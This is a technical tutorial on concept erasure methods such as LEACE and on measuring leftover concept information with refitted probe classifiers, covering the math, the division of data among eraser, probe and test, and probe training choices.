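# Measuring leftover concept information after erasure with refitted probe classifiers

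## Concept erasure and the probe that tests it

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal representation so that a simple classifier can no longer read a chosen attribute from it. The attribute might be the gender of the person a text describes, the part of speech of a word, or a medical device visible in an X-ray. Researchers usually test an erasure by training a new classifier on the edited representation and checking whether it does better than guessing. The result depends heavily on how they run the test, especially on which examples they use to fit the eraser, train the new classifier and score it.

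### Representations, probes and reasons to erase

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The list a layer computes for a given sentence or image is the network's *representation* of that input, also called an "embedding", "activation" or "hidden state". The length of the list is the number of dimensions, d, which is often 768. The *concept* is the attribute to remove. It is defined by labels that people or another program have attached to the inputs, and it usually has two values.

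A *linear probe* is the standard tool for testing whether a representation carries a concept. It multiplies each of the representation's d numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Training sets the weights using labelled examples while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and observed that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

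A good probe score shows that a linear classifier can recover the concept from the representation, but not whether the network uses it. One reason to erase a concept is to test for that use. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the concept, let the network continue with the edited representation, and check whether its performance drops. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, did this with the language model BERT, which predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any erasure. Accuracy fell to 71.0% after they erased a 45-class part-of-speech label with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure, a 2023 method), but was still 94.0% after they erased the same number of random directions, so BERT did rely on part of speech. An older eraser that removed 765 directions reduced accuracy to 14.6%, but removing 765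 random directions reduced it to 4.9%, so that result could not show what part of speech had contributed. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison to estimate how much a concept such as a symptom changes a language model's predictions in a disease-detection task.

Fairness is the older motive for concept erasure. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave the example of hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on race, gender or age. Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced the LEACE method in *LEACE*, where they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between the sexes in how often the classifier correctly identified a profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased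 representations, the gap grew back to 0.158.

Hospitals may want to erase concepts to protect patients' privacy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. The representations may also make it possible to infer that a patient had a chest tube, which discloses past treatment. A participating hospital knows which of its own patients had one, so it can train a classifier on their erased representations and apply it to other hospitals' patients. The new classifier that tests the erasure is therefore also the one an attacker would build. In a more routine use of erasure, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removes the source or language from document representations so that documents no longer cluster by where they came from.

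### The LEACE formula

An *eraser* is a map, fitted on labelled data, that edits every representation in the same way. LEACE is an affine eraser, meaning that it multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Among all affine maps that give the classes equal means on the fitting data, it changes the representations least, as measured by mean squared distance. With x for a representation and μ for the average representation, the formula of Belrose and colleagues reads

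r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The part to be subtracted is easiest to follow from right to left.

- x − μ centres the representation.
- W whitens it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. W is the inverse square root of Σ (a pseudoinverse, if some directions do not vary at all), and after multiplication by W every direction has variance one and no two dimensions correlate.
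- P picks out the part that goes with the label. Let c be the covariance between the representation and the label, a vector with one entry per dimension; for a two-class concept it points along the line between the class means. P is the orthogonal projection onto the line through Wc, so it keeps the component along that line and discards the rest.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening and puts the result back into the original units.

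The formula subtracts the part of x that varies with the label and leaves the rest. For a two-class concept, P has rank one, so a 768-dimensional representation loses only one dimension. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so it requires no iterative training.

Belrose and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. It has four points in the plane. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the overall mean is (0, 0). The covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The covariance with the label is c = (0, 1), so the first coordinate on its own is unrelated to the label. With these values in the formula, W⁺PW maps a point (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − x₁), and subtracting that from the point leaves (x₁, x₁). The two positive points land on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and so do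 the two negative ones, so both class means are now (0, 0).

Setting the second coordinate to zero would also have equalised the means, but it moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2, while LEACE moves them by 1. LEACE moves them less because x₁ correlates with x₂, so it can fill in part of the second coordinate from the first without reintroducing information about the label. This correlation is also why the formula whitens before it projects.

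### Linear guardedness

A representation *linearly guards* a concept if no linear predictor reaches a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the representation and always gives the same output. This must hold for every convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy of logistic regression. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of its values at each. Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation linearly guards a concept if and only if all classes have the same mean. The classes can still differ in other ways, such as how their points spread around that mean.

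One direction of the proof is short. For any linear predictor, the average loss over the examples of one class is at least the loss at the average prediction, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes share the same mean, that prediction is the same for every class, so the linear predictor does no better than a constant predictor that always outputs it, and hence no better than the best constant.

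Conversely, suppose that the class means differ and that logistic regression starts from the best constant predictor, with all weights at zero. For two classes, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁), where p is the share of class 1 and μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. This gradient is not zero, so a small step of the weights in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ brings the loss below that of any constant predictor. A linear probe can therefore use any difference in means, however small.

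The theorem concerns loss, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier defined linear guarding by accuracy, meaning that no linear classifier beats guessing the majority class. Because accuracy is not a convex loss, a representation can meet one definition but not the other. A more practical limit is that LEACE estimates its means from a finite set of examples, the *eraser-fitting sample*, and, as He and colleagues point out, guardedness on that sample does not automatically extend to new data.

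### Why the probe has to be new

A probe trained before the erasure is unreliable as a test afterwards, as the four points show. Before any editing, a linear probe with the score x₂ − x₁ gets every label right, since the score is +1 for the positive points and −1 for the negative ones. Suppose someone then erases the concept by deleting the probe's direction, projecting every point onto the line x₂ − x₁ = 0.

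| Label | Original point | After LEACE | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Mean of +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean of −1 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The class means still differ after the erasure, and a new probe that predicts +1 whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1 gets three of the four labels right. The old probe now gives every point a score of zero, so anyone who reran only that probe would report a perfect erasure. Deleting the new probe's direction too would remove the concept, but only by moving all four points to the origin, which would also destroy the harmless first coordinate.

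A *refitted probe* is a classifier trained from scratch after the erasure. The practice goes back to Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and, at the same time, to defeat an adversary, a second classifier trained to recover the author's race from the network's representation. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. But when they froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the adversarial training had not used. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues made refitting part of the erasure method. Their iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the representation, and repeats with a new classifier until none does better than guessing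 the majority class. On a set of English word vectors, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) still measures leakage by training a new probe, and cites the 2018 paper for the practice.

INLP needed so many rounds partly because of the directions it deleted, so the number of rounds is weaker evidence that networks spread a concept over dozens of directions. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) set up erasure as a game in which a projection is chosen to maximise the loss of a linear classifier while the classifier is trained to minimise it. They solved the game exactly for linear regression, where the best direction to delete is the covariance between representation and label. INLP instead starts by deleting the weights of the best regressor, which generally point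 in a different direction. (In the four-point case, the covariance direction is (0, 1) and the regressor's weights are (−1, 1).) For classification, the researchers found no exact formula, so they used R-LACE, an algorithm that alternates gradient steps for the projection and the classifier.

In a 2022 experiment on the language model GPT-2, the experimenter collected sentences about men and about women, took the model's representations between layers 23 and 24 of its 48, and trained a linear classifier that told the two kinds apart about 95% of the time. After a single projection removed this classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached about 90%. R-LACE, also limited to one direction, lowered the figure to about 50%. The two directions were related but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first projection barely changed the text that GPT-2 wrote, but after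 the second, the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explained such results geometrically in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They analysed the support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Its direction depends almost entirely on the points near the boundary, so deleting it can leave most of the two classes well apart. They proposed deleting the direction between the class means instead, and found that one such projection had the same effect on gender in word vectors as 10 to 15 projections with iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

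The 2023 LEACE paper gave a closed-form solution and proved that equal means are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure. It also showed that INLP had been removing far more than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues tried to erase part of speech from BERT, they let INLP remove 360 dimensions and a classifier still beat the majority guess, while LEACE removed only 17. Refitted probes are still needed because the theorem covers only the data on which the eraser was fitted, so whether the erasure carries over to other examples has to be measured.

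### The running example

Measurement is easier to reason about when the right answer is known in advance. Suppose a network computes representations with 768 dimensions, as all of He and colleagues' encoders do. The concept has two classes, and half of the inputs belong to each. Within each class, the representations follow a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance, so every coordinate has variance one around its class mean and varies independently of the others. In this sense, the coordinates are already whitened. The classes differ only in their means.

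Suppose we draw 22,000 labelled examples independently and split them into three samples. LEACE estimates its means and covariances from the eraser-fitting sample, which has 10,000 examples. After erasure, the refitted probe trains on the *probe-fitting sample*, which has another 10,000. The remaining 2,000 form the *test sample*, which we use only to score the probe. The probe's *fitting accuracy* is its accuracy on the probe-fitting sample, and its *held-out accuracy* is its accuracy on the test sample.

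Under these assumptions, the best classifier is linear. It projects each representation onto the line through the two class means and separates the classes at the midpoint. Its accuracy is Φ(δ/2), where δ is the distance between the means and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Accuracy is 84.1% at a distance of 2, 59.9% at 0.5, and 52.0% at 0.1. At zero, the two distributions are identical, so no classifier can do better than chance.

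In real representations, classes can differ in spread and shape as well as in mean, so a nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept after linear erasure. The Gaussian case removes that complication and isolates the effect of sample size. It also makes LEACE simple. The overall covariance is stretched only along the line between the class means, so whitening does not change that line's direction, and an eraser with the exact population means and covariances would delete only the component along it. The other 767 dimensions would carry no information about the concept, and a refitted probe would score 50% on new examples, apart from chance variation. An eraser estimated from 10,000 examples deletes a slightly different direction.

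## Dividing the data among eraser, probe and test

In the running example, the eraser, the probe and the test each use a separate sample. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, point out that earlier work often fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same examples. LEACE passes such a test automatically, even if the concept is still easy to read from new data.

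The table compares three ways of dividing labelled examples among the eraser, the probe and the test, assuming a linear probe trained to its minimum loss.

| Arrangement | What LEACE makes true by construction | What the probe's score measures |
|---|---|---|
| One sample for all three purposes | The class means are equal, so the probe is constant and scores at chance | Whether the erasure code works |
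| Eraser and probe share a sample, and the test sample is separate | The probe is constant, so it scores at chance on any test sample | Only the class balance of the test sample |
| Three disjoint samples | The class means are equal on the eraser-fitting sample, but not necessarily on the other two | How well a linear probe can learn the concept from new erased data and predict it on other new data |

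Using the same sample for every step is a sensible way to check software. EleutherAI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the documentation for the package that implements the method, includes such a check. The code generates 2,048 artificial examples with 128 dimensions and trains logistic regression on them before and after erasing the label. At least one weight must exceed 0.1 in absolute value before erasure, and all must be below 0.0001 afterwards. A failure would point to a bug or a probe that stopped training too early. A pass confirms that the class means match on those 2,048 examples, as the formula guarantees.

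### Why a separate test sample is not enough

Scoring the probe on fresh examples doesn't make the test stricter if the probe was trained on the eraser's data. In the running example, this would happen if we applied the eraser to the 10,000 examples it was fitted on, trained the probe on the erased examples, and scored it on the 2,000 test examples.

1. LEACE equalises the class means of the eraser-fitting sample, so by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear probe can beat a constant one on this sample.
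2. Both classes have the same average score and the logistic loss is strictly convex, so any variation of the scores around that average makes the loss higher. The best probe gives all 10,000 examples exactly the same score.
3. These examples vary in all 767 dimensions that the eraser has left, so a score that is constant across them cannot depend on any of those dimensions. It is therefore constant for every other representation that has passed through the same eraser.
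4. The probe predicts the same class for all 2,000 test examples. If half of them belong to each class, it gets 50% right.

The test sample does not appear until the last step, by which time the outcome is settled. (With fewer examples than dimensions, step 3 needs one more condition, which is that the probe starts from zero weights or pays a penalty for large ones. It then puts no weight on directions in which its training examples do not vary.)

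The four points from the earlier example illustrate this. LEACE, fitted on those points, sends any point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). Suppose there are two new points, (3, 1) with the label +1 and (−3, 2) with the label −1. The eraser moves them to (3, 3) and (−3, −3), where the sign of either coordinate tells them apart. But the four erased points consist of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each appearing once with each label, so a probe trained on them learns to give every point the same score. It therefore classifies one of the new points correctly and the other incorrectly.

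In most of machine learning, a separate test sample is enough because the main danger is a classifier that has memorised its training data. Here the probe has learned nothing, so the test sample only confirms that it is useless. An attacker or a later user of the data could still train a better probe on other examples.

He and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on the same erased representations of face photographs from the CelebA dataset. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders, a linear probe trained and scored on the eraser's data reached exactly 0.5 in every round of the experiment. Linear probes trained on photographs of other people and scored on photographs of a third group averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. This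 leakage is small, but a test on the eraser's own data could not have detected it.

The argument holds only for linear probes that reach the optimum. If training starts from random weights and stops early, what remains of those weights can move the test score slightly above or below chance. A nonlinear probe may beat chance even on the eraser's own data.

A 2023 experiment on the language model Llama-2-7b-chat showed that a probe's accuracy after erasure can depend on whether the probe and eraser share training data. The experimenters used pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and wanted to remove whatever in the model's representations distinguished the two. They split about 13,700 training pairs into halves, fitted the eraser on one half, trained a new linear probe on the other, and tested the probe on about 4,800 separate pairs. The probe still scored above 50% after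 LEACE and after a simpler method that deleted the direction between the class means. When they trained the probe on the same half as the eraser, its accuracy dropped to about 50%.

The experimenters chose separate halves to make sure that the removal did not merely cause "obfuscation". They explained that this meant a classifier could no longer learn the concept from the data used for removal, although other data from the same source still revealed it. They compared this to overfitting, which is the better description. The eraser matches the class means of one sample, including their chance fluctuations, and another sample has different fluctuations. LEACE applies the same affine map to both halves, and an ordinary linear classifier can use whatever remains in the second half, so the concept is not scrambled into a form that is harder to read, as "obfuscation" could suggest.

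### Results with three separate samples

Naowarat and colleagues made the three-way division part of their method. They estimate the eraser on a *space-train* set, train the probe on a *probe-train* set and score it on a *test* set. They measure leakage by the refitted probe's accuracy on the test set, which they compare with the share of the most common class.

They first repeated the biography experiment from *LEACE*, with gender (two classes) and profession (28 classes) as the concepts. They fitted the eraser on the dataset's training set, trained the probe on its development set and scored the probe on its test set. They did this for the ordinary pre-trained BERT and for five copies fine-tuned (trained further) to predict professions. They then experimented on HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech and represents each short stretch, or frame, of a recording. For HuBERT,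 the concepts were the speech sound in each frame (39 classes) and the speaker's identity (40 classes).

| Representation and concept | Most common class | Probe before erasure | Refitted probe after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained BERT, gender | 53.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| Pre-trained BERT, profession | 30.0% | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, gender | 53.5% | 96.1% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, profession | 30.0% | 84.1% | 38.0% |
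| HuBERT, speech sound | 7.8% | 87.8% | 29.6% |
| HuBERT, speaker | 2.7% | 79.9% | 54.4% |

Naowarat and colleagues describe leakage in pre-trained BERT as near-optimal, but gender leakage is five percentage points above the majority share. Two other methods that remove differences between class means left almost the same amount of gender information, 58.2% and 58.6%. This suggests the leakage came from estimating the means on one sample and applying the result to another, rather than from anything particular to LEACE.

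Leakage was much higher after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have made the information more redundant, so that several parts of the representation carry it. Redundancy is a problem for methods that delete a probe's direction, but LEACE equalises the means in every dimension, so redundancy cannot cause leakage on the data used to fit it. Another possible explanation is the network's own training data. If fine-tuning used the same biographies as the eraser, the network would probably represent them differently from biographies it had not been trained on, and an eraser fitted on the first group would work less well on the second. The network's training data is therefore worth checking. He and colleagues did this for their chest X-ray study, choosing a dataset that does not appear in the documented pre-training data of any of their three encoders.

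The speech experiment used a stricter division. The space-train set was five hours of speech from 40 people. The other two sets came from 40 other people, with 70% of each person's frames going to the probe and 30% to the test. After LEACE had removed the differences among the first 40 speakers, a new probe still identified the second 40 in 54.4% of frames. A shortage of frames probably isn't the reason, since HuBERT computes 50 representations per second and five hours of speech yield about 900,000. But 40 people are a small sample of how voices differ. Using only the 40 dimensions that LEACE removed, a probe identified the new speakers in 48.9% of frames, compared with 79.9% using the full representation.

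To test whether the eraser had overfitted to its 40 speakers, the researchers also fitted it on the probe-train set. Leakage fell to 2.7%, exactly chance. They took this as support for overfitting, but by the constant-probe argument, leakage would be 2.7% whether or not the eraser had overfitted. The eraser and the probe also now shared both speakers and frames. Fitting the eraser on some recordings of the 40 test speakers and training the probe on other recordings of the same people would separate the effect of sharing speakers from that of sharing frames.

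Their other comparison is more informative because it used separate data for the eraser and the probe. They fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers, none of whom appeared in the test, and varied how many dimensions it removed. They had to limit that number because the means of 1,172 speakers differ in all 768 dimensions, so removing every difference would leave nothing. The table also gives the error rate of a probe for speech sounds, to measure how much the erasure damaged other information.

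| Dimensions removed | Speaker accuracy afterwards | Speech-sound error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |
| 768 | 2.7% | 92.1% |

With 40 dimensions removed in both cases, leakage was 54.4% with the smaller group of speakers and 39.7% with the larger one. The larger set also had roughly 90 times as much speech, so the number of speakers may not explain the whole difference. Reducing leakage further required removing hundreds of dimensions. After 700 were removed, speaker accuracy was still a percentage point above chance, and the error rate for speech sounds had tripled.

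### New examples, new people or a new domain

"Held out" can mean that the test uses new examples from the same people, from new people, or from a new domain, such as another hospital or another kind of text. The right choice depends on where the erased representations will be used. A company that erases gender from the CVs of future applicants needs to test the eraser on new people. If it plans to use the same eraser in another country, it needs to test it on CVs from that country.

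The eraser's data must be separated from the probe's, and the probe's from the test data, but the two splits can be of different kinds. In the speaker experiment, the eraser's data shared no speakers with the probe's, whereas the probe and test data had to contain the same speakers, because a classifier cannot identify a speaker who was absent from its training data. With a concept such as gender, all three samples can and usually should contain different people.

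Letting the same people appear in two splits tends to bias the result, in a direction that depends on which splits share them. If the eraser and the probe share people, the probe finds less than it would in people the eraser had not been fitted on. The probe can score too well if it shares people with the test set. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person, and most people have the same gender label in all of them. A probe trained on 16 photographs of a woman may partly recognise her in the other four and predict the label it has learned for her. Its accuracy would then exaggerate how well an attacker could infer gender from photographs of someone they had not seen before.

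A new domain can cause leakage that more eraser-fitting data from the original domain would not reduce. In the running example, the means of the Gaussian classes are a distance of 2 apart. If the line between them turns by an angle θ in the new domain, an eraser that knows the original population exactly still deletes the old direction, which leaves a distance of 2 sin θ between the means. A turn of 14.5 degrees leaves a distance of 0.5, and the best new probe then reaches 59.9% accuracy.

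He et al. kept patients separate in their X-ray experiment, but all the images came from one hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Their results therefore apply to new patients at that hospital. They describe an attack by one hospital on another's patients, and testing that directly would require images from at least two hospitals.

### Splitting by group

When several examples come from the same person, patient or document, a random split of the examples will scatter groups across the three samples. Assigning each group as a whole to one sample prevents this.

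1. Choose the unit that will be new when someone uses the erased data, such as the patient, the author or the hospital. Put duplicates and near-duplicates into the same group. In audio and video, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so whole recordings should stay together even if the same speakers may appear on both sides.
2. List the groups, shuffle the list and assign each group to one sample. If the concept is rare, shuffle the groups with and without it separately, so that each sample receives enough of both.
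3. Check that no group identifier occurs in two samples, and count the examples of each class. He and colleagues required at least 30 examples of each class in the data that trained their attackers, and at least 20 in the data used to choose between them.
4. Estimate each quantity only on the sample to which it belongs. The eraser's means and covariances come from the eraser-fitting sample. If the probe needs standardised inputs, their averages and spreads come from the probe-fitting sample, as in He and colleagues' attacks.

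Suppose that the 22,000 examples had come from 1,100 people, with 20 examples each. A split of the same proportions would assign 500 people to the eraser, 500 to the probe and 100 to the test. The eraser would still have 10,000 examples, but examples from the same person are correlated, so they would be equivalent to fewer independent ones. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number as n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the number of examples, k is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 examples determine a class mean about as precisely as 950 independent ones would. The residual depends on how precisely the eraser estimates the class means, so it will be larger than it would be with 10,000 independent examples. Adding photographs of new people would reduce it, but adding 20 more of each existing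 person would barely help.

### Dividing a small dataset

Each of the three samples needs to be large for a different reason. A small eraser-fitting sample leaves a larger residual. A small probe-fitting sample may cause the probe to miss a residual, which makes the erasure look better than it is. A small test sample makes the score imprecise. When data are scarce, the eraser-fitting sample should be about as large as the one that will produce the final eraser, because the size of the residual is part of what the test measures. If an eraser fitted on 2,000 examples passes the test and is then refitted on 10,000, the new eraser will probably leak less, but it will not have been tested.

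Cross-validation allows every example in a small dataset to be used for testing. For example, a dataset of 5,000 examples from 500 people can be divided by person into five folds of 100 people. Each round uses one fold for testing and splits the other 400 people, for instance into 240 for the eraser and 160 for the probe, so the three samples are disjoint. Each round then fits a new eraser, applies it to the probe and test samples, trains a new probe and scores it on the test fold. After five rounds, each person has been in the test fold exactly once, so the score is based on 5,000 examples rather than 1,000.

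He and colleagues used a five-fold design of this kind, grouped by person for the photographs and by patient for the X-rays. In each round, they assigned 80% of the people outside the test fold to the eraser and 20% to the attackers, then held out a tenth of each group for model selection. Overall, about 58% of the data trained the eraser, 14% trained the attackers, 8% was used for model selection and 20% for testing.

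That division favours the eraser and can leave the probe with too little data. The X-ray dataset has 19,237 images, of which 1,423 show a chest tube. In each round, the attackers trained on roughly 2,800 images, including only about 200 with a tube. With so few positive examples, a linear probe with 768 weights could easily miss a faint signal, so a score near chance from this design would have been weak evidence of successful erasure. A more even split between A and B would make the probe more sensitive but the eraser slightly worse. One can also repeat each round with A and B swapped.

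The five probes in a cross-validation may score on different scales, so a score of 0.3 from one may not be comparable with 0.3 from another. He and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC within each fold and averaged the results, giving more weight to folds with more pairs of positive and negative examples. Since each round fits its own eraser, the average describes the erasure procedure at a given sample size rather than any single eraser. A hospital planning to release data through one particular eraser would do better to set aside some patients' data to test that eraser directly.

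Rotating the samples' roles cannot correct for an eraser that was fitted on the whole dataset before the split. Such an eraser may even push held-out accuracy below chance. Reusing the same test data is also a problem, because someone who tries several layers or erasers and keeps whichever scores closest to chance will report too little leakage, even with three disjoint samples. In their work with CelebA, He and colleagues reserved 2,035 of the people for exploratory work and did not open the data on the other 8,142 until they had fixed their hypotheses.

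## Choosing and training the refitted probe

Three separate samples make a fair test possible, but a badly trained probe can still give a misleading result. The signal that remains after LEACE is usually faint, and most training mistakes cause the probe to miss it, so the erasure looks more complete than it is. A few mistakes, such as tuning the probe on the test sample, make the erasure look less complete than it is.

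### Three kinds of linear probe

Most researchers use logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability and minimises the cross-entropy loss. A *least-squares classifier* codes the classes as +1 and −1, fits a linear function to those numbers and predicts the class from the sign. Adding a penalty on large weights makes it a *ridge classifier*. The simpler *class-mean probe* uses the difference between the two class means as its weights and sets its threshold halfway between them.

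For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression and least squares estimate the same direction, which is the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. The class-mean probe leaves out the inverse covariance matrix, which amounts to assuming that all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. That is true in the running example, where the class-mean probe does better because it has less to estimate.

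*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) shows how much accuracy is lost by estimating the covariance. For data like the running example's, an unpenalised least-squares probe with d dimensions and m training examples has a separation between the classes √(1 − d/m) times that of the class-mean probe. With 767 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the factor is 0.48, and held-out accuracy is 51.6% instead of 53.3%. With 10,000 examples, the factor is 0.96 and the difference almost disappears. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* recounts a similar finding by Bickel and Levina in 2004 that, with many variables, a rule that ignores all correlations can greatly outperform the classical linear discriminant, which estimates them.

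The class-mean probe can fail badly on real representations, which are rarely so regular. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and no relation to the concept, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class and class means 0.2 apart. A probe that uses only the narrow dimension can reach 84.1% accuracy. But with 1,000 training examples, the class means in the wide dimension typically differ by about 0.6 by chance, so the class-mean probe gives that dimension the larger weight and scores about 50%. Logistic regression with a light penalty would get close to 84.1%.

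Logistic regression with a tuned penalty is the safer default. When examples are scarce, the class-mean probe is a useful second test that takes little compute. Anyone who runs both should choose between them on validation data, because picking whichever does better on the test sample would exaggerate the leakage.

### Penalty strength

A penalty on the squared length of the weight vector keeps the probe from fitting noise. As the penalty on a linear discriminant grows from zero to infinity, its direction moves from that of unpenalised least squares to that of the class-mean probe. A penalty that is too weak or too strong makes the eraser look more effective than it is. If it is too weak, the probe fits chance patterns in its training data, and if it is too strong, the probe ignores differences in variance and can fail as in the two-dimensional case above.

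A penalty tuned on the original representations is likely to be too weak after erasure. In the ridge regression model of *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, the best penalty is the ratio of dimensions to examples, divided by the signal strength. If erasure reduces the signal strength to a tenth, the best penalty becomes ten times as large. This is a reason to retune the penalty after each erasure, using a grid that includes strong values.

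In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) chose the probe's penalty strength without using the test sample. Their data were representations of images labelled by whether a hand was touching an object, and they kept images from the same source video together when splitting the data. They fitted an eraser on one part and divided a second part into a fitting set and a tuning set for the probe. They trained probes with four penalty strengths on the fitting set and picked the strength that did best on the tuning set. They then retrained the probe with that strength on both sets together and scored it once on a third part.

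Tuning the probe on the test sample inflates its accuracy, so a good eraser appears to leave behind more concept information than it does. With 2,000 test examples, the accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing varies around 50% with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The highest of five such scores would average 51.3% if the scores were independent. Probes that differ only in their penalty make similar predictions, so the actual bias would be smaller.

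### Class weights

When one class is rare, an unweighted probe may never predict it. In the chest X-ray data of He and colleagues, 7.4% of images show a chest tube. Suppose the class means were still 0.554 standard deviations apart after erasure, as in the running example. An image would then have to lie about 4.6 standard deviations above the midpoint before a tube became more likely than no tube. Even the best linear probe would practically never predict a tube. Its accuracy would be 92.6%, the same as always predicting no tube, so someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the erasure was perfect.

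Class weights correct this by giving both classes the same total influence on the loss. But a weighted probe mislabels many examples of the common class, so its plain accuracy can fall far below 92.6% even though it has found a real signal. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracies on the two classes. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so it would have revealed the signal even without class weights.

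Weighting the classes does not affect the guarantee on the eraser's own data, because equal class means stay equal whatever weight each class gets.

### Standardisation

Standardising a dimension means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty on a probe's weights depends on the units of the inputs. If someone multiplies a dimension by 10, the probe needs a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect, and the penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 100. C = 1 can therefore mean a light penalty at one layer of a network and a heavy one at another, and a concept may seem better erased at the second layer only because the representations there have smaller values. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues trained all the probes they wanted to compare in the same standardised coordinates.

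The test sample should go through the same conversion, using the averages and standard deviations from the erased probe-fitting sample. Including the test sample in the calculation gives the probe information that a real attacker may not have. This usually changes the score very little, but it can make the erasure look slightly worse. Standardising the test sample separately can distort the score more. If its class balance or origin differs from that of the probe-fitting sample, its average will differ too, and the probe's threshold will be in the wrong place.

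Standardisation would make the class-mean probe work in the two-dimensional example, because it puts the narrow dimension on the same scale as the wide one. It does not remove correlations between dimensions, so it is no substitute for logistic regression.

### Convergence and a full specification

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so a solver improves the weights step by step. If the weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step is in the direction of the difference between the class means, as in the proof of linear guardedness. A probe whose training stops early therefore resembles one trained with a strong penalty on its weights, and it can miss a signal in a dimension where the data vary little.

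The stopping rule can also end training before the first update. Suppose a solver starts at zero and stops once no component of the gradient exceeds 0.0001. If each dimension of the running example had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 1, the largest gradient component at the start would be around 0.00002. The solver would stop immediately and return a constant probe, even though the classes would be as easy to separate as before. Standardisation prevents this failure.

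EleutherAI sets the tolerance to zero and allows 1,000 iterations when checking its software on the eraser's own data. Avitan and colleagues train their nonlinear probes for a fixed 200 steps. Using the same number of steps for every probe treats competing erasers alike, but a score near chance then needs to be checked with a longer run. If doubling the number of steps raises the held-out score, training had not finished.

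He and colleagues give a specification complete enough to copy. With labels y of +1 and −1, weights w, intercept b and n training examples, the logistic regression minimises

(1/n) Σ ωᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + ‖w‖² / (2Cn)

where ωᵢ is the class weight of example i.

- **Loss:** cross-entropy, with weights that balance the two classes.
- **Penalty:** C = 1 for the attackers, applied to the weights but not to the intercept. A larger C means a weaker penalty.
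- **Inputs:** erased representations, standardised on the attacker's own training data.
- **Solver:** L-BFGS, which uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, with a strong Wolfe line search to set the length of each step.
- **Stopping rule:** a gradient tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ or 1,000 iterations.
- **Arithmetic:** double precision.

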